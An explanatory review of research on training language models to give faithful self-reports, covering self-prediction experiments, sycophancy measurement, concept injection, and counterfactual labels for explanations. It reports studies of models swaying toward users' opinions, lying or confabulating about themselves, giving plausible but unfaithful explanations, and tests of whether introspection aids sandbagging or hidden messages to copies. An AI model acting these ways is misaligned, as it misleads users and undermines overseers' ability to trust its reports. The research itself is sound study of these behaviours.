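# Training Language Models to Report Accurately on Themselves, and the Risk of Rewarding Plausible Reports

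## What a model's report about itself is, and when it can be checked

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to continue text. People often ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, how sure it is, or whether it would do the same tomorrow. A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own behavior, the causes of that behavior, its dispositions or its internal states. Models produce self-reports fluently whether or not the reports are true, and researchers have begun training models to give true ones more often.

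Li (2024) points out in *Introspective Interpretability* that studying a network's internals usually requires specialized tools that most users cannot run, and is done on models far smaller than those in commercial use. If a model could report accurately on itself, a doctor could ask it directly instead. But training a model to do this requires correct answers. The correct answer to a question about a model, called the ground truth, is a fact about the model found without relying on its own report. A researcher can sometimes find it in seconds, but for some questions nobody knows how to find it.

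### One answer and five questions about it

Among the examples that Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, give is a multiple-choice question about the source of the oxygen that photosynthesis produces. The options are water, oxygen, carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide, and water is right. Suppose a user puts this question to a chatbot and adds "I think it's carbon dioxide", and the chatbot answers carbon dioxide. The user could then ask it:

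- What would you answer to the next question on the sheet?
- Did my suggestion change your answer?
- Are you generally swayed by suggestions?
- What concept is active in you right now?
- Did you want to please me?

A chatbot will reply to all five in the same confident prose, but the ways a researcher can check the replies differ a great deal.

A researcher can easily check a model's prediction of its own answer by asking it the question in a separate conversation. Binder and colleagues do this at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, so that there is only one answer to compare with the prediction. In this task, which they call self-prediction, the model has to predict something about its output without first producing that output. They ask for a property of the answer, such as whether it would have been either B or D, because a model asked for the answer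 itself could ignore the words "what would you say if" and just do the quiz question.

A counterfactual test can check whether the suggestion changed the answer. Researchers change one part of the input, rerun the model, and see whether its behavior changes. If the chatbot answers water without the suggestion and carbon dioxide with it, the suggestion caused the change. Researchers call the tendency to shift toward a user's views sycophancy, and *SWAY* (2026) argues that calling a model sycophantic is already a causal claim, since it implies that the same model would have answered differently if the user had expressed another view. The test should change only the user's opinion and keep the facts the same, because a model that changes its answer in response to new evidence is behaving sensibly.

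The influence also comes in degrees. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) added lines of the form "[Source] thinks the answer is (X)" to questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and varied whether the source was a professor, a friend or a dog. Across three families of open models the hint moved the log-odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant average amount. If p is the probability of that answer without the hint and p′ its probability with the hint, then

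log(p′ / (1 − p′)) ≈ log(p / (1 − p)) + δ.

Take δ = 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration. An answer that started at 20% rises to about 53% and probably wins; one that started at 2% rises to about 8% and almost certainly does not. The push was the same in both cases. "Did my suggestion change your answer?" therefore has two possible ground truths, one about the answer the model gave and one about the odds behind it, and a researcher has to choose between them before scoring any report. (The shift persisted even when the prompt described the source as inaccurate, or warned the model not to trust it.)

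A model's written reasoning does not settle whether its report about itself is accurate. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a hint can shift the distribution of answers even when the reasoning never mentions the hint.

Tests that edit the input face a serious objection. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models can give different outputs to the same prompt on different runs, and that deleting a comma may be enough to change a prediction. Perhaps removing any sentence would have flipped the photosynthesis answer. This seems a good reason to distrust a single rerun and to compare the edit with harmless edits of similar size over many runs, but a weaker reason to give up on the method.

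"Are you generally swayed?" asks about a disposition, so the result of one quiz question cannot answer it. One way to get ground truth is to count how often the model is swayed over many questions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that the model answers correctly, and still answers correctly after the options swap places. The sycophancy rate is the share of these questions on which at least one stated wrong opinion changes the model's answer. Such rates vary a lot between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The average share of answers that moved to the hinted option ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, and hints that expressed a user's opinion were among the most effective. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic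 AI* (2026) cites another measurement, in which statements like "I believe the answer is X" produced agreement with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average over seven model families, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. The two studies count different things, so their figures are not comparable. But within each study the rates vary enough that a stock reply such as "only occasionally" will be roughly true of one model and badly wrong about another.

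The other way is to implant a habit and then ask about it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose on behalf of invented characters, such as a Gregor Samsa shopping for washing machines. Each character had a randomly drawn weight for each of five attributes, including noise and price, and preferred whichever machine had the higher weighted sum. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights. In a fresh conversation, they then asked the model to give the weights as numbers. Because the weights were random, the model could not infer them from common sense about washing machines.

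Training does not always instil the intended weights exactly, so Atkinson and colleagues estimated the weights the model was using from its actual choices. They scored the model's reports against these estimates rather than the intended weights, and defined faithfulness as the correlation between the estimated and reported weights. (Correlation depends on relative sizes, so doubling every reported number would not change the score.) One could test the quiz habit the same way by training a model to follow suggestions in chemistry and ignore them in history, then asking it when it follows suggestions.

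Reports about which concept is active in the model are harder to check, since nobody can tell from the output which one it is. Researchers get around this by adding a concept themselves, a technique known as concept injection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jack Lindsey of Anthropic took the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated request. He then asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. In some trials it described the concept, describing the one for capitals as "overly intense" and "high-volume". The experimenter knows which concept was added, but researchers dispute what a correct reply proves. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that models may detect only that something is odd.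 The experiment also differs from the quiz, where nobody injected anything.

The question "did you want to please me?" has no accepted ground truth, partly because people disagree about what would make the answer true. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that saying a system wants something is a way of predicting what it does, as when someone says that a thermostat finds the room too cold. On that view, the sycophancy rate might settle the question. Others hold that "wanting" refers to something deeper in the system, which rerunning the quiz would not reveal. The model's reply can't serve as its own evidence either. *Don't Ask* (2026), a paper on what numerical self-ratings measure, cites work in which self-reports shifted with the framing of the conversation while the state of the task stayed the same.

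A report is checkable if researchers can obtain ground truth for it, and uncheckable if no accepted ground truth exists when the model is trained or used. New methods can make an uncheckable report checkable. Before anyone had tried concept injection, for example, a model's report of an active concept would have seemed about as hard to check as its report of a wish.

### Faithful reports and plausible ones

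Suppose the user asks the chatbot why it chose carbon dioxide, and the chatbot replies that plants take in carbon dioxide and give off oxygen, so the oxygen must come from there. Many readers would accept this explanation. But if the counterfactual test shows that the chatbot answers water whenever the user makes no comment, the explanation leaves out the user's comment, which changed the answer.

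A faithful report matches what happened in the model, or is true of the model. A plausible report is one that a reader or grader would find convincing, whether or not it is true. Neither guarantees the other. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may get a question wrong and still faithfully describe how it went wrong. In Li's example, a model that diagnoses acid reflux because the user suggested it should report, "My diagnosis is being influenced by the user's suggested answer." That report would be faithful but would do little to reassure a patient.

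Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness, since it takes only human ratings or a comparison with explanations that people wrote. Users also like plausible explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that the demand for friendly interfaces may make explanations more plausible but less faithful. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) said that the ground truth about a model's reasoning is inaccessible, so they tested whether explanations are consistent with the model's later behavior. They found that the result depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. Their view is compatible with the rerun test above, which shows whether the answer depended on the suggestion but not how the model got from the suggestion to the answer.

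When a report is false, it matters whether the model was confabulating or lying. A confabulation is a false or unfounded self-report that sounds sincere and isn't intended to deceive. People also confabulate. In classic experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which both van Duijn and colleagues and Singh and colleagues cite, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Lying requires an intention to deceive, and *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. Calling the photosynthesis explanation a lie would therefore require evidence that the model registered the user's influence and gave a different explanation anyway. To test for lying rather than confabulation, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses questions whose true answers the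 model knows, gives the model a reason to mislead, and counts how often it doesn't give the true answer.

*Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) uses a broader definition of deception than the one above. It reports that when a user shared a personal experience and invited a response in kind, a reasoning model invented a past for itself on about 40% of turns, with remarks like "I also grew up around the elderly". The paper counts this as deception because a model has no childhood and the user is misled. Those two facts don't meet the definition above, so "confabulation", the paper's own name for the behavior, fits better. The remedies also differ, because a lying model already has the information and needs an incentive to report it, while confabulation has to be fixed by connecting the model's report to its state.

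A report can also go wrong by being true only by luck. For example, a chatbot might correctly say that it is swayed by suggestions, but only because it has read that chatbots are. Atkinson and colleagues therefore require a report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that the process it describes must cause the description. They use the word "introspection" only for reports with both properties. Other authors define the term differently. Here, it means reporting on oneself through privileged access, which is information about a model that the model can use in its reports but an equally informed second model cannot.

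### What an untrained model has to go on

A model without special training will still answer questions about itself, and one source of its answers is human writing. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the training text is full of first-person descriptions of thoughts and feelings, which a model can reproduce without any link to its own condition. They add that the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious as readily as one that denies it.

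The developer is another source. Companies fine-tune their models, training them further on a smaller, more specific set of texts, partly to give them a persona. Binder and colleagues discuss the sentence "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI". It is true when GPT-4o produces it, but it probably comes from the fine-tuning data or the prompt. A model's statement that it is bad at three-digit multiplication is a less clear case. If the model had received a lot of negative feedback on such problems, another model with the same records could have drawn the same conclusion.

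*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' statements about their own behavior with predictions based on how other models behave. It concluded that models have "a theory of AI behavior, not a self-model". Frontier models from three laboratories were better than smaller ones at predicting what AI assistants do in general, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. In the quiz, such a model might say that it tries to weigh suggestions carefully but can sometimes be influenced, which describes assistants in general rather than the one the user asked about.

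### How the training works

Training on self-reports uses the same methods as the rest of a model's training, with questions about the model as the exercises.

In supervised fine-tuning, a researcher pairs questions with the answers the model should give, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more likely. In the quiz example, the researcher reruns the model without the suggestion, sees that its answer changes, and trains the model to answer "yes" when asked whether the suggestion mattered.

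In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward makes the better ones more likely. The reward can come from a program that checks each answer against a known result or from a second model trained to imitate human ratings. A program could compare a self-report with the rerun, but a rating model can judge only the text unless someone also gives it the rerun.

Preference training uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses those pairs to adjust the model toward the better answers, without a separate reward model. Whoever marks the pairs decides whether "better" means truer or more agreeable to read.

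An adapter is a small set of weights that researchers add to a model and train while keeping the original weights fixed. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. Atkinson and colleagues used thin tables of width 8. For a square table with 4,096 rows, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of the almost 17 million that full fine-tuning would adjust.

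Li notes that training a model to explain itself may change its behavior, so that the explanations it learned are no longer true of it. This problem applies to all of these methods when they are used to teach a model about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* reports a similar effect, in which fine-tuning a model on records of its own behavior could improve its predictions of that behavior but also changed the behavior. A researcher may have to keep rerunning the quiz during training.

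Even then, the quiz provides no correct answer to train on for whether the chatbot wanted to please. In 2023, the philosopher Robert Long and the AI researcher Ethan Perez proposed training models on questions about themselves that have verifiable answers, hoping this would also make their other self-reports more reliable. Training on predictions, causes, habits and injected concepts might teach a model to consult its own state before it replies, but it might equally teach the model what an accurate-sounding reply looks like. It is therefore unclear whether this training would make a model's answer about wanting to please the user more trustworthy or only more convincing.

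## Training a model to predict its own behavior

A model's predictions of its own answers are the easiest self-reports to check. At first, researchers trained models to predict only whether their answers would be right.

### Earlier work on knowing whether one knows

Two papers from 2022 started this line of research: *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, and *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. In the version of the task that Binder and colleagues describe, the model reads a factual question and, before answering, states how likely it is to answer correctly. The researcher then checks its answers to see whether the stated probabilities are calibrated. If they are, the model correctly answers about 80% of the questions for which it stated 80% confidence.

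A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and these probabilities are well calibrated in models that have had only their initial training. A model may still fail to predict its own accuracy, because it has to report how likely it is to be right without first producing an answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might form a distribution over answers internally and then express it in words, such as "I'm 80% confident I know the answer".

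A model could also predict its own successes without consulting anything internal, by learning from its training examples that it usually gets capital cities right and the dates of minor battles wrong. Binder and colleagues name two tests that could provide evidence against this explanation. One is to try the model on very different questions, where those patterns should no longer help. The other is to train a second model on the first model's record and see whether it predicts the first model's successes equally well. They report that several studies found the skill carried over to new kinds of questions to some extent, though the set-ups varied widely. Kadavath and colleagues ran the second test on models about as capable as GPT-3 and found mixed but generally positive results.

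Whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model, so a model may be able to predict exactly what it will say without being able to tell whether it is true. Binder and colleagues removed this complication by asking models only about their own output.

### How Binder and colleagues trained the models

The paper first appeared in October 2024, and the final version was presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 70B from Meta ("Llama" from here on). Developers have since released much stronger systems, so the scores below may be a poor guide to what this training would achieve now.

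To make a training example, Binder and colleagues gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", and recorded its answer at temperature 0. They then extracted a property of that answer. If the answer was "Togo", for instance, the property could be its second character, "o". Next, they wrote a hypothetical question that quoted the prompt after the words "Suppose you were asked the following" and asked for the second character of the response. The training example paired this question with the reply "o" and did not include the word "Togo".

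Other questions asked for the response's first or third character or one of its first three words, or asked whether it would start with a vowel. If the answer was a number, the model might have to predict whether it would be even. For multiple-choice prompts, the model had to say whether it would pick one of two named options. Some prompts posed a small dilemma, such as whether a company should raise its prices significantly, and the model had to predict whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option.

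They fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 such examples, in a single pass to discourage memorization. These came from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences to complete, lists of countries, lists of colors, dilemmas about wealth, dilemmas about power, and a collection of science questions called ARC. They tested the models on six other datasets: story sentences, lists of animals, lists of English words, dilemmas about short-term gain, dilemmas about self-preservation, and MMLU questions. The properties were the same in training and testing, so a model that had learned to give the second character of its Wikipedia completions now had to give the second character of the animal it would name.

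As with the photosynthesis question, asking for a property of the answer keeps the model from simply answering the prompt. To give the second character, the model has to arrive at an answer and also work out that answer's second character. For the same reason, Binder and colleagues did not allow chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, because a model that could first write "Lion" would then only have to read off the "i".

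Raw accuracy means little here because some properties are easy to guess. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, a predictor that always answers "even", whatever the prompt, is right 80% of the time. Binder and colleagues therefore compared every score with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. They calculated this baseline separately for each model, task and property, and counted any score that didn't beat it as a failure.

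### What the training achieved

Before training, the models did about as well as this baseline. After training, average accuracy on the held-out datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. Results differed widely between properties, as these figures from Binder and colleagues show.

| Property to predict | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama before | Llama after |
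|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
| Even or odd | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Matches a described stance | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
| Among two named options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

The "before" columns make the untrained models look worse than they were. Models without this fine-tuning refused about half of the hypothetical questions, saying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said. Binder and colleagues scored these refusals as wrong answers, which probably explains why GPT-4o scored only 40.4% on a question with two possible answers. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the models learning to answer at all. A fairer comparison is between two trained models,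 since both nearly always answer.

### Comparison with an outside model

Binder and colleagues made that comparison by training a second model to predict the first. They recorded Llama's behavior after its self-prediction training, then trained GPT-4o on examples of it, matching the number and mix used to train Llama. GPT-4o was more capable overall, so if the examples contained everything there was to learn about Llama's behavior, it should have predicted that behavior at least as well as Llama did.

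Llama predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on Llama's behavior. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama trained on GPT-4o's behavior. A difference in general ability could explain one of these gaps but is unlikely to explain both. GPT-3.5 was an exception, with an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points over outside models.

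Perhaps the outside model needed more examples. Binder and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o on between 1,000 and 30,000 examples of Llama's behavior. Its accuracy went from 30.8% to 35.2% by 10,000 examples and then stopped rising. (These runs came out a little higher than the main comparison, but still more than 13 points below Llama's own score.)

The wording of the questions may also have lowered the outside model's accuracy, because the examples asked GPT-4o what "you" would answer when the correct reply described another model. To test this, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict GPT-4 with "another model" in place of "you". Accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted its own answers with 48.6% accuracy.

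Binder and colleagues define introspection by this advantage. In their definition, a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. They could not give the outside model all of Llama's training data, so they assumed that examples of Llama's behavior would work about as well. They acknowledge that one outside model's failure doesn't prove that all others would fail. Researchers still disagree about whether such an advantage shows privileged access.

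### Predicting a range of answers

At higher temperatures a model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt in different ways. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is "a" in "cat" and "bat" but "e" in "bear". A perfectly calibrated model would reply "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30% if asked what the second character of its answer would be.

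The training gave the models no direct information about these proportions. It used only answers at temperature 0, so the example for this prompt would have contained the "a" from "cat" and nothing about bears. An outside model trained on the same examples would have no record of how often the first model gave its second choice.

To test calibration, Binder and colleagues took 1,000 prompts and sampled both the actual answers and the predictions 20 times each at temperature 1. They sorted the actual probabilities into bins, and within each bin compared the average actual probability p with the average predicted probability q. With K bins, the mean absolute deviation is

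MAD = (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |p_K − q_K|) / K,

in percentage points, and a lower value is better. For the second character of animal names, Llama's deviation was 23.0 without training and 8.7 after self-prediction training. Training for cross-prediction, in which one model learns to predict the other, brought it down only to 21.3.

GPT-4o was better calibrated after self-prediction training on all four properties that the researchers examined, but Llama's results were mixed. Llama improved clearly on first words and second characters, but not on predicting its stance on dilemmas. Its deviation there was 25.3 after self-prediction training, slightly worse than 24.8 without training and much worse than 19.5 with cross-prediction.

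A model may be calibrated without knowing its own probabilities. It could settle on an animal internally, at random and in the usual proportions, and then report its second letter. Over many runs, its replies would come out in the right proportions even if it had no view about how often it says "cat". This still depends on the model's own tendencies, which the outside model lacks, but it requires less self-knowledge than the word "calibrated" suggests.

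### Changing the model after the training

A model could also have learned a fixed description of its habits during fine-tuning. To test for this, Binder and colleagues changed the model's habits and checked whether its predictions changed with them.

Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 ordinary answers by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the new training data contained a hypothetical question. In their example, the original model continues the list "France, Japan, Portugal" with Somalia, and the altered model continues it with China. If asked for the second character of its response, the altered model should now reply "h", whereas a model that relied on a description of its old self would reply "o".

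On held-out prompts where the behavior had changed, the altered GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. The gap was widest for questions about dilemmas, at 76.0% to 24.0%. Those two figures add up to 100% because the question has two possible answers and the test included only prompts where the answer flipped. For the third character, the gap was only 24.9% to 18.3%.

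Fine-tuning often makes a model's answers less varied, which would by itself make the altered model easier to predict. When Binder and colleagues adjusted the test prompts to remove this effect, the averages were 36.3% for the new behavior and 21.3% for the old, so the loss of variety does not explain the result.

GPT-4 showed a larger gap, with predictions that matched its new behavior 33.6% of the time and its old behavior 12.2%. Llama's predictions also matched the new behavior more often on average, but its predictions about which options it would pick matched the old behavior 69.6% of the time. When trained on more than 1,000 examples of Claude's answers, the models began to lose their ability to predict their own behavior altogether, although early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would help. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o and GPT-4 were doing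 more than reciting a stored description. It tested only one kind of change, so it doesn't show how closely a model's reports follow its behavior in general.

### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues propose that a model might predict its own behavior through a mechanism they call self-simulation. A language model produces each piece of text by passing everything before it through a series of layers, a process called a forward pass. Suppose a model would continue the prompt "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", but is asked only for the second character of that continuation. The earlier layers might first arrive at "Fuji", much as they would if the model were answering directly. Later layers could then pick out the "u" without the model having to write the whole word.

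Self-simulation would explain why a model is bad at predicting another model's behavior. GPT-4o could simulate itself, but to predict Llama it would have to rely on what it learned from examples. Self-simulation would also explain why a model's predictions change when its behavior does, since the simulation would run on the current model.

After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its response 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. This drop also fits the idea that the model predicts its behavior by simulating it internally. A model normally writes each word before choosing the next, but to predict the third word in advance, it would have to work through all three in a single pass. The drop alone is weak evidence, though, because later words are harder for anyone to guess. Binder and colleagues present the mechanism as speculation and leave the search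 for it inside the models to future work.

### Did the training teach only the format of the question?

Critics of the paper described much the same process in less impressive terms. On their account, the fine-tuned model learns to ignore the words "Suppose you were asked" and treats "What would be the third letter of your response?" as a roundabout way of asking for the third letter of the next country in the list. It would then be unsurprising that a model predicts itself best, because it is answering almost the same question twice. One critic compared this to splitting a dataset in half and fitting the same kind of statistical model to each half. The two fits will probably resemble each other more than they resemble a different kind of model, without any introspection being involved.

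The researchers replied that untrained models are bad at the task, which would be odd if the hypothetical were just a rephrasing. Before training, Llama's predictions matched GPT-3.5's behavior better than GPT-3.5's own predictions did. But refusals counted as errors, and a model that declines to answer may still be able to, which weakens this reply. The critics also suggested that the untrained models may have tried to do something more complicated with the hypothetical and got confused, and that fine-tuning taught them to stop.

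The researchers also pointed out that the plain prompt asks for a country while the hypothetical one asks for a letter, so the model has to do some extra work. The critics accepted this but called it ordinary multi-step reasoning. A model can name the mother of the 42nd president of the United States without first writing "Bill Clinton", and no one thinks that requires introspection.

By this point the two sides nearly agreed. The researchers accepted that the words "if you were asked" may make no difference, and said the important thing was the source of the intermediate fact. Any capable model can learn who the 42nd president was, but the country a model names after Laos, Peru and Fiji depends on the model, and the outside models could not learn another model's answer even from tens of thousands of examples.

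The critics are probably right about what the models do, and their explanation is close to the self-simulation hypothesis. But the result may still be meaningful. If introspection means reporting through privileged access, a model that runs its own answer through its own layers is introspecting. This access is very limited, though, because it gives the model only its answer, not why it gave that answer or what state it was in.

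The researchers defended even this limited kind by comparing it to a thought experiment. A person who imagines facing the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley would kill one person to save several, may learn something about their own values from what they imagine doing. The comparison seems fair for the question about wealth-seeking options, where the predicted choice reveals something about the model, but it seems weak for the question about the second letter of a country's name.

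One critic suggested that a better test would ask a model to predict features of long texts it would write, since it could not simulate the whole text beforehand. A person who dislikes violent films can predict that they would pan a slasher movie without composing the review in their head, because they know something general about their own taste. A model with real knowledge of itself should be able to make similar predictions about its own writing.

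### Where the method failed

Binder and colleagues also asked models to predict features of longer texts they would write, such as whether a movie review would be positive or negative, what the main character of a 500-word detective story would be called, and how many words an explanation of photosynthesis would take. Most models did no better than the baseline of guessing the most common answer. Self-simulation would explain this, since a model would have to work through a long text in one pass. But the models also showed no sign of consulting general facts about themselves, as a person would.

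The training also did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tasks that test what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Its overall score was 0.47 before self-prediction training and 0.48 after. They also trained a comparison copy on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, so that it could learn the format without having to predict itself. It scored 0.49. The one clear improvement from self-prediction training was on Predict Tokens, a task that closely resembles the training, where the score rose from 0.26 to 0.41 while the comparison copy stayed at 0.26.

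The training also did not help GPT-4o predict whether it would answer a question correctly, the task with which this line of research began. Guessing between the two possible replies would score 50%. The self-prediction model scored 50.7%, about the same as the untrained model's 50.5% and below the comparison copy's 55%. Earlier studies had some success training models on this task directly, so the problem seems to be that practice on letters and words does not carry over to it.

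Introspection could in principle help a model coordinate with copies of itself without communicating, hide messages in text that only a copy would notice, or deliberately underperform on a test. Binder and colleagues checked for all three and, reassuringly, found no clear improvement in any of them.

They also concede that the skill currently has no practical use, because anyone who wants to know the second character of a model's answer can run the model and look.

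Predicting the effect of hints like those in the photosynthesis quiz is more useful, because users rarely rerun a chatbot to check whether they swayed it. In the October 2024 version of the paper, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when the user followed up with "Are you sure?". Llama learned to predict this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline. But GPT-4o, trained on the same record of Llama's behavior, predicted Llama's responses with 76.5% accuracy. The researchers also found no self-prediction advantage when models predicted whether a user's stated opinion would influence them.

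The two-point difference is too small to mean much, whereas Llama had led GPT-4o by about 17 points on the earlier tasks with letters and words. One possible reason for the contrast is that, to predict whether a follow-up will sway it, a model would have to work out its answers with and without the follow-up and compare them, rather than simulate one short answer. Another is that the questions on which Llama changes its answer may share a feature, such as difficulty, that any model can learn to recognize. Llama's reports about its own sycophancy were right about three-quarters of the time, and an outsider with the same records could have made them just as well.

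## Training a model to say what caused its answer

When a chatbot gives a strange answer, most users ask it why. Nobody has a list of correct replies to that question, so researchers cannot train a model on it as directly as on "what will the second letter be?" But they can test one suspected cause at a time and train the model on the results.

### From a rerun to a training label

The label comes from rerunning the question without the user's suggestion, as in the photosynthesis quiz. It is "yes" if the chatbot's answer changes and "no" if it stays the same, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds right.

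A single rerun can mislead, so careful labelers compare rates over many runs. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) label an edit "yes" if it changes the rate of a behavior by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changes the rate by at most 15. They discard edits that fall in between.

Free-form explanations need a different kind of score. Researchers often use counterfactual simulatability, on which an explanation is good if it lets a reader predict what the model would do on an edited version of the input. The reader is usually another language model, called the simulator. Its score is

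gain = (share of correct predictions with the explanation) − (share of correct predictions without it).

Suppose the chatbot explains that plants take in carbon dioxide, so the oxygen must come from it. A simulator that relies on this explanation will predict that the chatbot gives the same answer when the user makes no suggestion, and will be wrong. If the chatbot writes that it would have picked water but went along with the user, the simulator will predict water and be right. The subtraction is needed because a simulator with some knowledge of biology might have predicted water without the explanation.

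### The hint setting

In most of this work, researchers put the suspected cause in the prompt. The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Miles Turpin and three colleagues tested models on prompts with biasing features, such as the phrase "I think the answer is (A)". According to Hase and Potts in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the models' written reasoning relied on selective interpretations of the evidence to reach conclusions that seemed predetermined.

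Researchers now call this the hint setting. It is convenient because the experimenter knows in advance which cause to test and can measure the effect from a single letter. It is also narrow, because with one known cause and one known effect, a model can do well by learning when to cite the hint, without working out which of a hundred phrases in a long prompt made the difference. Karvonen and colleagues examined a case where the cause was a phrase no experimenter would have thought to plant. A model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

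### Naming the word that mattered

A slightly broader approach looks for the most influential word in an ordinary sentence. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, hid each word of a text in turn and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer ŷ dropped:

influence of word w = p(ŷ | full text) − p(ŷ | text with w hidden).

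When a model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative, the word with the largest influence would be "hate". The researchers used the most influential word to build explanations in three styles. In the attribution style, the model names the word. In the redaction style, it copies the sentence with the word blanked out. In the counterfactual style, it changes the word so that the answer should flip ("I love waking up early"). They trained Tulu 2, an older open model, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, then counted how often the edit that an explanation implied flipped the model's answer.

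The labels were far from perfect. On short social media posts, hiding the most influential word flipped the 7B model's answer only 34% of the time, compared with 12% for words the untrained model named itself. Training on these labels still helped. For the 13B model on the same kind of posts, the share of explanations that passed the test rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for attribution, from 11.0% to 20.4% for redaction and from 30.3% to 59.5% for counterfactuals. Scores fell in three of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. Training the models on correct classification answers helped little, so the gain came from the explanations.

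A model that had practiced only naming the word also got better at blanking it out and at replacing it. This transfer between styles is encouraging, but all three styles depend on identifying the same influential word, so a model that has learned to find it can use that skill in any of them. Transfer to new tasks was weaker and appeared reliably only for attribution. After training on sentiment, the 13B model gained 7.2 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and 4.4 points on sorting news by topic.

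Doi and colleagues considered whether the model had simply memorized a list of emotional words. It had not, because on news it named words such as "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks". But a person who knew nothing about the model would pick much the same words, and the study did not train an outside model for comparison. The low scores also need careful interpretation, because if a post contains both "hate" and "awful", hiding either one may leave the answer unchanged even though both contributed.

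### Rewarding a mention only when it is deserved

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) train models with reinforcement learning. In one example, the model reads "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" and has to say whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit. If the researchers insert "secretly" before "stayed" and the answer changes from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the model's explanation of the new answer should mention that word.

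The model gets a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer, or leaves out one that did not, and 0 otherwise. It writes 16 explanations for each prompt, and training favors those that score above their group's average. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the inserted words changed the answer. A model that always mentioned the inserted word, or never did, would therefore get only half of the available reward.

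Progress was measured by the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset. For example, if the insertion mattered in half of the cases, a model that mentioned it in 80% of those cases and 30% of the others would score about 0.50.

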